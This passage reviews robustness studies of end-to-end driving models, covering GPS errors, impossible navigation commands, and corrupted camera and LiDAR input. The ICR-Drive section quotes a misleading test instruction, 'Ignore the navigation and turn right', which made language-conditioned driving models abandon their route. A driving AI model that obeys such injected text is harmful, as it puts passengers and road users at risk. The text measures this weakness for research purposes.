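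Wong and colleagues disturbed the camera input so that the network's waypoints pointed in the wrong direction. In TCP, the waypoints changed but the car stayed in its lane, because a rule replaced the network's steering. When the researchers switched the rule off, the car left its lane.

NEAT stayed on course even without its rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. To test the rule more directly, Wong and colleagues replaced the direction from NEAT's network with a constant wrong one. The car then stayed in its lane only when the rule was on.

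These tests covered only two places in one simulated town. With the rule on, TCP appeared robust to the disturbance even though its network was not. The rule protected only the steering. With all three agents tested, including TCP and NEAT, the car stopped when the disturbance made the network plan to stop.

The rule helped because GPS was correct in every run. With a wrong position, the same rule could override a network that was steering correctly. Suppose the network is following the lane from its cameras, and the agent switches to the target point whenever its direction differs from the network's by more than 10°. A sideways position error of 2 m creates a difference of 11.3° when the target is 10 m ahead, so the agent would steer towards the misplaced target. At 30 m, the difference is only 3.8°, so the agent would keep following the network. Actual thresholds vary between agents.

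GPS signals can be forged, as Shen and colleagues note, so a false position may be deliberate. Yet the tests on end-to-end models have used only random errors, not slow drift or a constant false position, and none added GPS noise alone in closed-loop driving. The P2-TTA paper disturbed only the camera images in its closed-loop runs of five models on ten Bench2Drive routes. The test of MemoryDrivoR by Löwens and colleagues isolated position errors, but it was open-loop.

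## Wrong, missing and misleading navigation commands

A wrong navigation command can send the car down a different road, or towards one that doesn't exist, whereas an error in the car's position moves a target point by a few metres. If the road allows the commanded manoeuvre, the model should carry it out, even where the human driver in the recording went another way, because the command is often its only information about the route. If the road doesn't allow it, the model should disregard the command and continue safely along a road that does exist.

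Only a test with both valid and unsafe navigation commands can show whether a model takes the scene into account when responding to a command. Otherwise, a model could pass by obeying every command if all of them are valid, or by ignoring every command if all of them are unsafe, such as a turn into a wall.

### Impossible commands in CARLA

Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the first benchmark for the second requirement. They used T-junctions in one CARLA town, each missing the right turn, the left turn or the road straight ahead. At ten junctions of each type, they gave the agent a command to take the missing road. They then repeated the runs with "follow lane", the command normally used between junctions, as if the navigation system had failed to detect the junction.

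A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction. Stopping before the junction or taking any existing road counted as safe. There was no other traffic, the weather was clear, and the agents had been trained in the same town.

Two of the five agents came from earlier work. Learning by Cheating was trained by imitation and MaRLn by reinforcement learning. Carton and colleagues trained the other three, also by reinforcement learning. One received images in which the simulator had correctly labelled every pixel, for example as road or lane marking. The other two received ordinary camera images, and one of them also learned to produce the labels while learning to drive.

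| Agent | Ordinary routes completed (%) | Unsafe, impossible command (of 30) | Unsafe, "follow lane" (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 100 | 15 | 8 |
| MaRLn | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| Labelled images | 100 | 19 | 16 |
| Camera images | 82 | 8 | 8 |
| Camera images, also learns labels | 90 | 2 | 1 |

All three agents that completed every ordinary route did badly with impossible commands. The hardest case was "straight on" with no road ahead. Learning by Cheating usually drove into whatever was in front of it, while MaRLn tended to stop in the middle of the junction. The agent that learned labels turned left or right instead and made no unsafe choice in ten runs. It also completed 90% of ordinary routes, which requires following valid commands, so in this town it came close to both following valid commands and staying safe when given impossible ones.

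Carton and colleagues think the agent with labelled images relied too heavily on lane markings. These junctions have no markings inside them, so the agent would start turning as commanded and then line up with the markings of the road it was joining. If that road didn't exist, nothing corrected the turn. The camera agents had trained on images with rain, blur and erased patches, which sometimes hid the markings, so they may have learned to use the pavement as well. Carton and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by hiding some of the labels during training, but they did not do so.

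They also conclude that learning to see and drive at the same time makes an agent more robust. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from single agents that differ in several ways.

### Random commands on NAVSIM

In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the commands given to TransFuser on NAVSIM, where it receives a command instead of a target point. The model scored 84.0 PDMS with correct commands, 84.7 with random ones and 84.4 with none. With the same command in every scene, it scored between 84.2 and 84.4. Hua and colleagues conclude that many end-to-end models fail to use navigation information.

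That conclusion depends on whether they changed the command given to a trained model or trained new models with the changed commands. They state that all the results come from identical training parameters, which suggests that they trained a new model for each setting. The baseline of 84.0 also differs from the 83.4 that Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) measured for the released TransFuser model in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*.

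The figures therefore most likely come from a retraining ablation, so they don't show how a model trained on correct commands would respond to a false one. They also don't show that commands do harm, because the three TransFuser training runs in *NAVSIM* differed by more than the 0.7 points here. Fu and colleagues found that retraining ReCogDrive without the command made similarly little difference.

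PDMS is also a poor test of whether a model follows navigation commands, because no term in the score measures this. A path that takes the wrong turn still earns credit for its progress before leaving the route. Even with no progress, a safe and comfortable path scores 7/12 of the maximum, or about 58 points. NAVSIM also normally gives each scene only the command that matches the human's path, so a model that ignores the command but guesses the human's direction loses no points for it.

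Hua and colleagues changed the command at test time in two example scenes, using the released TransFuser model. At an open junction where the human driver turned right, the model failed to carry out "straight on" or "left". In a roundabout where the correct command was "left", a false "right" led the model to plan a path against the traffic. With the command set to "unknown", the model planned about as well as with the correct one in both scenes. Two scenes are too few to show how often either failure happens, but the roundabout shows that a trained TransFuser can follow a wrong command even when doing so is dangerous. This can happen even though a model trained without commands can score just as well.

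### A more detailed route description

Hua and colleagues partly blame training commands that don't match what the car is doing. A car going straight on at a roundabout first moves well to one side, so the software labels the scene as a left turn. A driver may also change lanes early for a distant turn while the command is still "straight on".

Their alternative gives the model a short series of points along the centre of the planned road, up to 40 m ahead, and text like that of a navigation app. The text gives the current manoeuvre, its distance and duration, and the next manoeuvre. They trained their own vision-language-action model, SNG-VLA, with different combinations of these inputs.

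| Route information | PDMS | PDMS with text added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| Navigation command | 86.1 | – |
| 2 points, 20 m apart | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| 8 points, 5 m apart | 87.2 | 87.6 |

The command added only 0.2 points, while four route points and the text together added 2.3. The same kind of information raised TransFuser's score from 84.0 to 85.5. Some of the gain may come from information that a real navigation app wouldn't have, because Hua and colleagues calculated each manoeuvre's duration from the human driver's future path. They added noise to the route points to limit a similar problem.

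Route points share a weakness with target points in CARLA. Hua and colleagues found that closely spaced points constrained the model too much when it had to avoid obstacles. On Bench2Drive, SNG-VLA had a much higher driving score than VAD (67.17 against 42.35) but succeeded in only 11.1% of overtaking situations, against VAD's 24.4%. The higher driving score shows that SNG-VLA can use correct directions, but Hua and colleagues did not test whether it would reject a false route.

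### The Controllability Measure

In December 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced a score that directly rewards obedience. They selected NAVSIM scenes with a junction no more than two seconds ahead and listed every direction the road allowed. The model plans once for each of these commands, with the same sensor data each time. If *C* is the set of permissible commands and *T^c* is the path planned under command *c*, the Controllability Measure is

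$$\text{CM} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \text{NAVI}(T^c) \times \text{PDM}(T^c)$$

NAVI, the compliance term, is 1 if the last waypoint lies on a lane of the commanded route and 0 otherwise. PDM is the usual driving quality score, with progress measured along the commanded route.

Suppose a junction allows "straight on" and "left", and a model always goes straight with a quality of 0.9. It scores 1 × 0.9 under "straight on" and 0 × 0.9 under "left", so its CM is (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. If a right turn were also possible, the model's CM would be 0.30. A model that followed both commands with a quality of only 0.6 would have a CM of 0.60, so a model that follows commands can score higher than one that drives better but ignores them.

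The test set has 1,512 scenes and a total of 3,531 permissible directions. A model that always took the human driver's direction would therefore comply with about 43% of the commands, or somewhat more if some of its paths ended on a lane shared by two routes. Hydra-MDP, which scores thousands of fixed candidate paths and picks the best, complied with 69.6%. If it followed every command that matched the human driver's direction, it followed slightly under half of the others.

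Wu and colleagues then added the alternative commands to the training data. No human had driven in those directions, so they used the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidate paths as the example to imitate. They also built NaviHydra, a version of Hydra-MDP that learns to predict whether each candidate path follows the command. SSR is a camera-based planner that combines the command with its view of the scene. The table shows the scores before and after the extra training, on a scale of 0 to 100.

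| Model | Compliance | Driving quality | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 |

All four models followed commands more closely but drove less well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models following more turn commands, since turning is harder than driving straight. Comfort scores fell by 10 to 15 points for SSR and TransFuser, which generate their own waypoints, but by less than 3 for the two models that choose from fixed paths. SSR and TransFuser may not have learned to drive the new turns smoothly.

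This difference in obedience hardly shows up in the ordinary NAVSIM test. When Wu and colleagues removed the compliance prediction from NaviHydra's training, its compliance fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the ordinary test, but from 87.6% to 64.8% on the junctions with alternative commands.

The Controllability Measure tests only whether a model follows commands that the road allows. A model that obeyed every command would get a full score for compliance, even if it would also turn the wrong way into a roundabout when told to.

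### Commands that come too early or too late

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PlanContext*, tested both requirements on 23 released models in November 2026. They ran each model twice on the same NAVSIM scene, once with the original command and once with a different one. The correct response to the new command depended on the situation:

- **Available.** The car would reach the commanded turn within two seconds, so the model should take it.
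- **Still ahead.** The turn was 4.5 to 8 seconds away, so the model should stay on its current road for now.
- **Impossible.** The road had no such turn, and no lane to move into on that side.
- **Already passed.** The car was at least 5 m down another branch and should continue along it.

To succeed, a plan had to pass three checks: make the right decision, keep the whole car on the permitted road at all eight half-second steps, and meet NAVSIM's safety and comfort requirements. The model also had to make a sensible decision when given the original command. The table gives the percentage of plans from all 23 models that passed each check.

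| Commanded turn | Scene-command pairs | Right decision | On permitted road | Safe | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 334 | 44.9 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 10.0 |
| Still ahead | 251 | 94.4 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 62.9 |
| Impossible | 5,285 | 92.5 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| Already passed | 580 | 88.1 | 46.9 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

When commanded to take an available turn, the models headed for it in 44.9% of cases, close to the estimate for Hydra-MDP above. The success rate was much lower, at 10.0%, because more than half of the plans that chose the right road didn't keep the car within it.

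In 92.5% of cases with an impossible command, the new command did not pull the plan off course, so failures like TransFuser's roundabout plan were uncommon. The low success rate for turns already passed is harder to interpret. The models made the wrong decision in only about 12% of these plans, but more than half of the plans left the permitted road. In these scenes the car is in or just past a turn, and only the plan made under the new command is checked for leaving the road, so some plans might have left it under the original command too.

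The next table gives each model's success rate when the turn was available and its average success rate over the other three situations, weighted equally. It also gives PDMS with the original commands, on the full NAVSIM test and on the 5,911 scenes selected for PlanContext.

| Model | PDMS, full test | PDMS, selected scenes | Turn available (%) | Other three situations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
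| OneVL | 88.9 | 80.8 | 22.5 | 68.8 |
| ReCogDrive (imitation) | 86.0 | 78.6 | 21.3 | 55.4 |
| ChainFlow-VLA | 95.2 | 83.1 | 21.0 | 58.9 |
| DrivoR | 94.0 | 83.6 | 19.8 | 61.2 |
| ReCogDrive (reinforcement) | 90.5 | 78.9 | 18.6 | 53.9 |
| NoRD | 85.7 | 75.8 | 17.7 | 49.3 |
| GoalFlow | 88.3 | 79.8 | 15.6 | 63.9 |
| StateMLP | 65.5 | 57.0 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| SUV | 90.9 | 81.6 | 14.7 | 69.9 |
| TransFuser | 83.4 | 74.2 | 13.8 | 53.0 |
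| WoTE | 88.2 | 79.2 | 13.5 | 60.4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 12.6 | 56.3 |
| AutoVLA | 92.1 | 80.9 | 12.3 | 59.8 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 4.5 | 63.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 79.8 | 3.3 | 65.4 |
| DP-VLA | 88.6 | 88.4 | 1.8 | 66.1 |
| CLOVER | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.6 | 57.4 |
| Curious-VLA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 0.6 | 60.6 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.3 | 90.2 | 0.6 | 57.3 |
| SimWAM | 91.0 | 90.8 | 0.3 | 56.7 |
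| DiffusionDriveV2 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| Drive-JEPA | 93.7 | 94.2 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| DynVLA | 87.2 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 64.5 |

The results for DynVLA and StateMLP show why a test needs both commands that the model should follow and commands that it should ignore. DynVLA never succeeded when the turn was available, but it did well in the other situations, where ignoring the new command is correct. StateMLP, a simple network that receives only ego status and the command, took an available turn more often than most models. It has no information about whether a road exists, and it succeeded in only 8.7% of the other cases.

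Neither building a model on a language model nor a high PDMS ensures that it follows commands. Some vision-language-action models rank near the top of the table and others near the bottom. Of the four models with the highest PDMS on the full test, ChainFlow-VLA and DrivoR were among the best at taking an available turn, while CLOVER and Drive-JEPA almost never took one.

On the selected scenes, Li, Gao and colleagues found that models with a higher PDMS tended to respond worse to changed commands (rank correlation −0.54). This comparison may be flawed, because the eight models at the bottom of the table scored almost the same on the selected scenes as on the full test, while the other 15 lost 7 to 12 points. If the selected scenes were simply harder, all 23 should have lost points. One possible explanation is that the "original" command in these runs did not always match the one NAVSIM normally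 supplies. That would lower the scores of only the models that use the command, and make the models that ignore it seem to drive better.

### Turns at short notice and ambiguous labels

The models were worst at taking available turns that were very close. In the third of cases with the nearest turns, they succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% in the third with the most distant ones. Part of the reason may be physical. Braking from speed *v₀* to *v₁* over a distance *d* requires a deceleration of

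$$a = \frac{v_0^2 - v_1^2}{2d}$$

A car at 10 m/s with the turn one second away has 10 m to slow down. To reach 5 m/s in that distance, it must brake at 3.75 m/s², which is hard braking. With two seconds' notice, 1.9 m/s² would be enough. The criteria for an available turn include the time to reach it but not whether the car is going too fast to take it. The human driver was often heading elsewhere and had no reason to slow down.

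Past motion may also make a command to turn harder to follow. In the training data, cars that held their speed and heading just before a junction probably went straight on, so this ego status conflicts with the command. PlanContext left ego status unchanged, so it can't separate this effect from the physical limit.

Li, Gao and colleagues also tested commands to move into a neighbouring lane, which the models carried out in only 0.45% of cases. NAVSIM's labels may be part of the reason. A scene is labelled "left" or "right" if the point 20 m ahead on the centre line of the route is more than 2 m to that side. On a bend of radius *R*, the point is about 20²/(2*R*) metres to the side, so any bend with a radius under 100 m gets one of these labels. The same label can therefore mean a turn, a lane change or a bend in the road, and training on it gives a model little basis for treating "left"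 on a straight road as a request to change lanes.

### Rewording written instructions

Some models receive the route as a written instruction, which can be unclear as well as wrong. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested two of these models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in closed-loop driving in CARLA. They kept the route, weather, traffic and random seed the same and changed only the text. For an instruction to turn left ahead, the four kinds of rewording were:

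- **Paraphrase.** The meaning stays the same, as in "Just up ahead, take a left."
- **Ambiguity.** The text leaves out details such as the direction, as in "Make a turn up ahead."
- **Noise.** The text contains typing errors, odd punctuation or capital letters.
- **Misleading text.** The text contradicts the route, as in "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

They used templates to write eight versions of each kind of rewording. The table shows the driving score with the original text and how much each kind of rewording changed the score.

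| Model and routes | Original | Paraphrase | Ambiguity | Noise | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, short | 70.4 | −14.9 | −15.2 | −14.4 | −33.6 |
| BEVDriver, short | 70.2 | −9.0 | −9.8 | −0.5 | −32.5 |
| LMDrive, full | 35.6 | +5.1 | −7.1 | +9.4 | −4.4 |
| BEVDriver, full | 48.9 | −5.6 | −17.7 | −6.1 | −14.3 |

Misleading text had the largest effect on the short routes, mainly because the cars left the planned route. LMDrive's average route completion fell from 74.9% to 45.5%, and BEVDriver's from 81.3% to 43.3%. Penalties for collisions and other infractions changed much less.

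Hamid and colleagues treat this as a weakness, since a few words can override the intended route. But the driving score measures progress along the original route, and the models receive that route only through the text. If the instruction is "right" and a right turn is possible, a model that turns right meets the first requirement but still loses points. The test doesn't separate these cases from instructions that the road doesn't allow. No model can recover a direction that an ambiguous instruction leaves out. The losses under paraphrase and noise are clearer evidence of a fault, because the instruction still contains the information the model needs.

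On the full routes, though, LMDrive scored higher with paraphrases and typing errors than with the original text. Noise raised its score by 9.4 points when Hamid and colleagues used templates to write the new versions, but lowered it by 5.0 when they used GPT-4o. They report no confidence intervals, and differences of this size on the full routes may depend on the particular wording or on chance. On the short routes, paraphrasing lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points with the templates and 17 with GPT-4o, which is stronger evidence that wording matters.

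Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasonBreak* that corrupting the text of navigation commands also degraded Alpamayo-1.5's driving, about as much as corrupting its other text input did.

One remedy for infeasible instructions is to reduce their influence on the driving model. *Cartender* (2026) does this with a learned score of how well each instruction fits the scene. The score cut the share of infeasible instructions the model carried out from 53.4% to 14.2%, but the model also carried out fewer feasible instructions (43.8%, down from 61.6%).

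Much of that improvement may not require any judgement about the scene. The average of the success rates on feasible and infeasible instructions rises from 54.1% without the learned score to 64.8% with it, but a fixed setting that did not depend on the scene reached 61.9%. The score only weakens an instruction, and the model cannot explicitly refuse or propose another manoeuvre. *Language2Drive* (2026) recommends training and scoring two abilities separately: avoiding a prohibited action and completing a useful alternative.

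## Corrupted and missing LiDAR

LiDAR and cameras record much of the same scene, so a model that receives both could in principle keep driving with only one if the other fails. None of the model's other inputs can replace a navigation command in this way.

Cameras and LiDAR can't fully replace each other. Prakash, Chitta and Geiger (2021) introduced TransFuser in *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* to combine the strengths of both. They point out that a LiDAR point cloud doesn't show whether a traffic light is red or green and is sparse at a distance. A camera image shows the light's color but doesn't measure distance directly.

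Chitta and colleagues estimated how much LiDAR adds by retraining TransFuser without it. They tested ensembles of three trained networks on CARLA's Longest6 routes, which have dense traffic. The camera-only version (Latent TransFuser) had a driving score of 37.3, compared with 47.3 for the full model, and hit other vehicles more often (3.7 times per kilometre, compared with 2.5). But single networks from the first training run of each version scored almost the same (42.2 and 42.5), so the benefit of LiDAR on these routes is uncertain even when the sensor works perfectly.

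What happens when the LiDAR fails in a model that has learned to use it depends on how the model combines the two sensors.

### How TransFuser mixes the two sensors

TransFuser exchanges information between its image and LiDAR branches at four stages. At each stage, the image branch supplies 110 tokens, one for each cell of a 22 × 5 grid, and the LiDAR branch supplies 64 from an 8 × 8 grid. A transformer processes all 174 together. In simplified form, it updates the features *f* of token *i* as

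$$f_i' = f_i + \sum_{j \in \text{camera}} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{LiDAR}} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where *v* is the information that each token offers and the weights α depend on how well the two tokens match. The updated features return to their own branches, and after the last stage the model adds the two branches' outputs.

This calculation doesn't measure whether a sensor is working, and the final sum has no setting that turns a branch off. If the LiDAR returns no points, its 64 tokens remain, because each also contains a learned code for its position, and they still receive a share of the weight.

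A LiDAR fault can also reach the image branch early. Chitta and colleagues examined the five tokens with the highest attention weights for each token at road junctions. At the first stage, nearly every image token had at least one LiDAR token in its top five, while almost no LiDAR token had an image token in its top five. By the last stage, most tokens of both kinds had a token from the other sensor in their top five. These weights show a path along which a fault can spread, but they are a poor measure of what changes the plan, as the tests on PlanT 2.0 showed.

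### Why clean training data need not teach a fallback

Suppose a model needs the distance to a stopped car and has two estimates of it. The camera estimate *d_c* has a typical error σ_c of 2 m, and the LiDAR estimate *d_l* has a typical error σ_l of 0.1 m. If the errors are independent, the blend with the smallest average squared error is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{d_c/\sigma_c^2 + d_l/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_l^2}$$

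This gives the LiDAR 99.75% of the weight. Suppose mud blocks the LiDAR and the model interprets the missing points as 50 m of free road. If the car is 20 m away and the camera estimates that distance correctly, the blended estimate is still 49.9 m.

To rely on the camera when the LiDAR is faulty, the model would have to increase σ_l. Clean training pairs of images and point clouds include no faulty LiDAR, so a model that always uses the same weights has the lowest possible error on that data. The model might still cope with some faults, but its training doesn't require it to.

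A common remedy is to hide one sensor at random during training. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) object that many faults affect only part of a sensor's view. For example, mud can cover one corner of an image, or dirt can block one wedge of a LiDAR scan. Ignoring the whole sensor then wastes the part that still works.

### Weighting each region by its reliability

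Tao and colleagues' method, published in August 2026, estimates the uncertainty of every region and uses it to weight the features. It first trains a camera network to label the image and estimate depth, and a separate LiDAR network to map the road and detect vehicles. For each output, the networks also predict an uncertainty value *V* at every pixel.

The training software damages the inputs itself, so it knows where the damage is. It records the damage at each pixel as a number *M* between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed). The network then learns to match the target

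$$\log V_{\text{damaged}} = \log V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

With α = 3, the value used for most outputs, a destroyed pixel should have about 20 times the uncertainty of a clean one.

A second training stage keeps these networks fixed and learns how to combine their features:

1. For each sensor, the model rescales the uncertainty maps of its two outputs so that they are comparable, and adds them.
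2. It reduces the sum to the coarse grid on which it stores the sensor's features. Each cell takes the highest uncertainty found within it, written V̄.
3. It calculates a local weight for each cell, exp(−η V̄), where η is a learned positive number. Higher uncertainty always means less weight.
4. It takes the lower quartile of V̄ for each sensor, which is low as long as a quarter of the cells are reliable. It compares the two quartiles to divide its trust between the sensors, and keeps each share between 0.15 and 0.85.
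5. It multiplies the features in each cell by the local weight and the sensor's share of trust.

The model then averages and combines the weighted features and predicts the waypoints.

For example, suppose η is 0.5 for the local weights and 0.1 for the trust calculation, and V̄ is 2 in clean cells and 20 in damaged ones. If dirt blocks a fifth of the LiDAR grid, the local weight in the blocked cells falls from 0.37 to 0.00005. The lower quartile is still 2, so the two sensors still have equal shares of trust and the model still uses the LiDAR data from the other cells. If the whole LiDAR fails, its lower quartile rises to 20 and its share of trust falls from 0.50 to 0.25.

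In Tao and colleagues' measurements, this worked better for LiDAR faults than for camera faults. With 90% damage to the LiDAR alone, the average weight on its features fell from 0.25 to 0.01. With the same damage to the camera alone, the camera's weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still above the LiDAR's 0.34. When both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of the camera network's uncertainty values. The camera network also barely responded to colour shifts, although these were mild.

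### Driving scores on Longest6

Tao and colleagues compared five models on the Longest6 routes. For each route, the software drew one of eight camera faults, such as blackout, motion blur or mud, and one of five LiDAR faults, such as a blocked wedge or missing distant points. It applied them to every frame from the camera, the LiDAR or both.

The paper gives no scores for clean input, so the first column of the table uses Chitta and colleagues' earlier results on the same routes. Because those models used three cameras instead of one and combined three trained networks, the column is only a rough reference. A dash means no score is available.

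| Model | Clean input (earlier study) | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 37.3 | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | – | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 22.5 | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 47.3 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Variance-guided | – | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

The variance-guided model outscored TransFuser by 10.5 points with camera faults, 8.5 with LiDAR faults and 13.7 with both. It completed more of each route and had fewer or less serious infractions. In one example with simulated darkness, TransFuser treated a gravel shoulder as road and left the road at a bend, while the variance-guided model stayed on it.

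When either the camera or the LiDAR was corrupted, the model that weights them equally did worse than a model that had only the corrupted sensor. With a corrupted LiDAR and a clean camera, it scored 16.2, slightly below the model with only the corrupted LiDAR. But equal weighting was also the weakest of the designs that combined camera and LiDAR in Chitta and colleagues' tests with clean input, so the corruption isn't the only reason for its low scores.

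TransFuser benefited from having two sensors. With camera faults, it scored 32.1, while the camera-only model scored 18.4. It is unclear whether TransFuser would have done better by ignoring a corrupted LiDAR, because Tao and colleagues did not test the camera-only model with a clean camera. The camera-only model scored 37.3 in the earlier study, close to TransFuser's 36.4 with LiDAR faults.

The size of the new method's advantage is also uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points for these two models. By a rough calculation, only the gap with both sensors corrupted is more than twice its standard error. Chitta and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs of a single trained TransFuser ranged from 44 to 59 on these routes. The variance-guided model came first in all three settings, so the evidence that it performs better is more convincing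 than the exact size of the gaps.

Some of the difference between the models may also come from the training data rather than the weighting. The variance-guided model trained on the same 13 kinds of fault that appeared in the test, though with different random seeds and sometimes milder damage. Tao and colleagues say that all the models had the same training data, but they don't say whether the others also trained on damaged versions of it.

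In a separate test with about half of both inputs damaged, the median waypoint error was about 0.3 m with all the weights on and 1.3 m with them off. The difference probably exaggerates the weights' value. The network was trained on weighted features, so turning the weights off changed the scale of its features even where the sensors were clean.

Predicted uncertainty can also help a car that has no second sensor. In *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021) drove a Toyota Prius with a LiDAR-based network and triggered a LiDAR failure every 50 m. At each moment, the network predicted the steering for the car's current position and for points further along the road, so each point had several predictions by the time the car reached it. Taking a plain average of these predictions spread the effect of each failure over the following metres. Weighting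 them by certainty let the car rely on predictions made before the failure, and the safety driver intervened less often. This works only for short failures, because the car soon passes the last point that the earlier predictions cover.

### Camera and LiDAR changes on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, July 2026) reports tests of 41 camera and 31 LiDAR changes on a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three bends, no lane markings, and parked vehicles partly blocking its lane.

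They tested a camera system and a LiDAR system separately, without combining the sensors. The camera system was an end-to-end network that predicted only steering from a single image. It was trained on 150 drives along the same street. The LiDAR system was Autoware Mini, a conventional modular pipeline that groups LiDAR points into obstacles, plans a path around them on a detailed map and follows that path. It got its position from a satellite and motion-sensing system accurate to about 2 cm. The LiDAR results therefore show how faults affect driving in general, not how they affect end-to-end models.

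The camera changes had five intensity levels and the LiDAR changes had three. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) had set the camera levels by eye in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They strengthened each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last understandable version as the maximum, and divided the range below it into five equal steps.

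Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied every change to a recorded drive and measured how much the output differed from the original. For the camera network, they used the squared difference in steering angle. For the LiDAR system, they used the percentage of the original obstacle detections that remained. They then applied the changes live on the moving car, starting at the highest level and trying lower ones only after a failure. Some changes were too slow to apply live, such as two detailed snow simulations that took more than 20 seconds per LiDAR scan.

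The table shows some of the LiDAR results. The delay is the average time the software took to alter one scan. The last two changes affected only the points on detected objects.

| LiDAR change | Detections kept, average (%) | Detections kept, worst level (%) | Delay (ms) | Result on the road, weakest to strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower field of view | 38.0 | 23.4 | 1 | Completed, collision, collision |
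| Points removed at random | 73.9 | 64.7 | 1 | Completed at the strongest level |
| Fewer laser beams | 75.1 | 64.6 | 1 | Completed, collision, collision |
| Simplified fog | 77.1 | 52.4 | 2 | Collision at every level |
| Region cut out | 94.4 | 91.0 | 114 | Completed at the strongest level |
| Impulse noise | 96.5 | 94.7 | 1 | Collision, too little steering, collision |
| Uniform noise on objects | 97.0 | 94.6 | 115 | Collision at every level |
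| Cutout on objects | 97.4 | 94.9 | 14 | Completed at the strongest level |

Impulse noise preserved more than 94% of the detections even at the highest severity, but the car failed at every severity level. Randomly removing points eliminated about a third of the detections at the highest severity, yet the car completed the route. Using fewer laser beams eliminated almost the same number of detections but caused two collisions. Uniform noise across the whole scan preserved over 90% of the detections, but the failing run ended after 10% of the route.

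The camera network showed the same mismatch. A filter that kept only fine image detail typically changed the steering-wheel angle by 18°, one of the smaller effects, but at the highest level the car hit something after 96% of the route. Artificial raindrops changed the angle by about 51°, yet the car completed the route at the highest level. Still, the largest steering changes often caused failures. With artificial snowflakes, the steering swung so wildly at four of the five levels that the run could not begin.

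Across all the changes, the effect on the recording correlated only moderately with the failure rate on the road. The rank correlation was 0.56 for the camera network's steering and 0.40 for the LiDAR system's lost detections. None of the five cases with the largest steering error on the recording was among the five with the highest failure rate.

Some of this mismatch may be due to chance, because the team usually did only one drive for each change at each level. Delay is another possible cause, because a car at 20 km/h travels 0.64 m in the 115 ms needed to add noise to the objects. But cutting out a region took just as long without causing a failure, while impulse noise took about a millisecond and caused a failure at every level.

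### How feedback turns small errors into crashes

In a live test, each steering error carries over into the next image. A simple model of this process is

$$y_{t+1} = (1-k)\,y_t + b_t$$

where *y* is the car's distance to one side of its intended path, *k* is the fraction of that distance the system corrects at each step, and *b* is the new error. A recording measures *b* but not *k*, because the human driver keeps *y* close to zero.

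Suppose the system corrects 10% of its offset at each step. If every new error is 5 cm to the right, the car drifts until it is 50 cm off its path. If the 5 cm errors alternate between right and left, the car is never more than 5 cm off its path. The squared error on a recording is the same in both cases.

A change to the input can also weaken the network's ability to correct the car's position. If blur hides the edge of the road, the network may predict nearly the right steering from the centre of the lane but fail to respond once the car is off-centre. Without correction, a constant error of 5 cm per step moves the car 1 m in 20 steps. This may be why some image changes that had only small effects when tested on the recording made the car leave its path at a bend.

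The timing of missing detections matters for the LiDAR system. The recording contained 640 scans, five per second. If a parked car disappears from five scans in a row, those scans make up less than 1% of the recording, but the Passat travels 5.6 m during that second. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw vehicles vanish and reappear between scans during the live drives, which would make the planner keep changing its path.

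The percentage of detections kept also doesn't account for false detections. Noise moves points, so it could create false obstacles or make real ones appear larger, while losing a detection may be harmless if the object is far away. This could explain why both kinds of noise in the table caused failures at every level, while three of the changes that removed points did not. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not count false obstacles, so this explanation is a guess.

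### Moving the LiDAR and shifting its image

A misplaced sensor produces a persistent error because it shifts every frame in the same direction. Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) discovered this partly by accident in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*. They trained networks to steer a Lexus along narrow gravel rally roads in Estonia, using either a camera or a LiDAR that produces images. Each LiDAR image records distance, the strength of the reflected laser light and the ambient infrared light.

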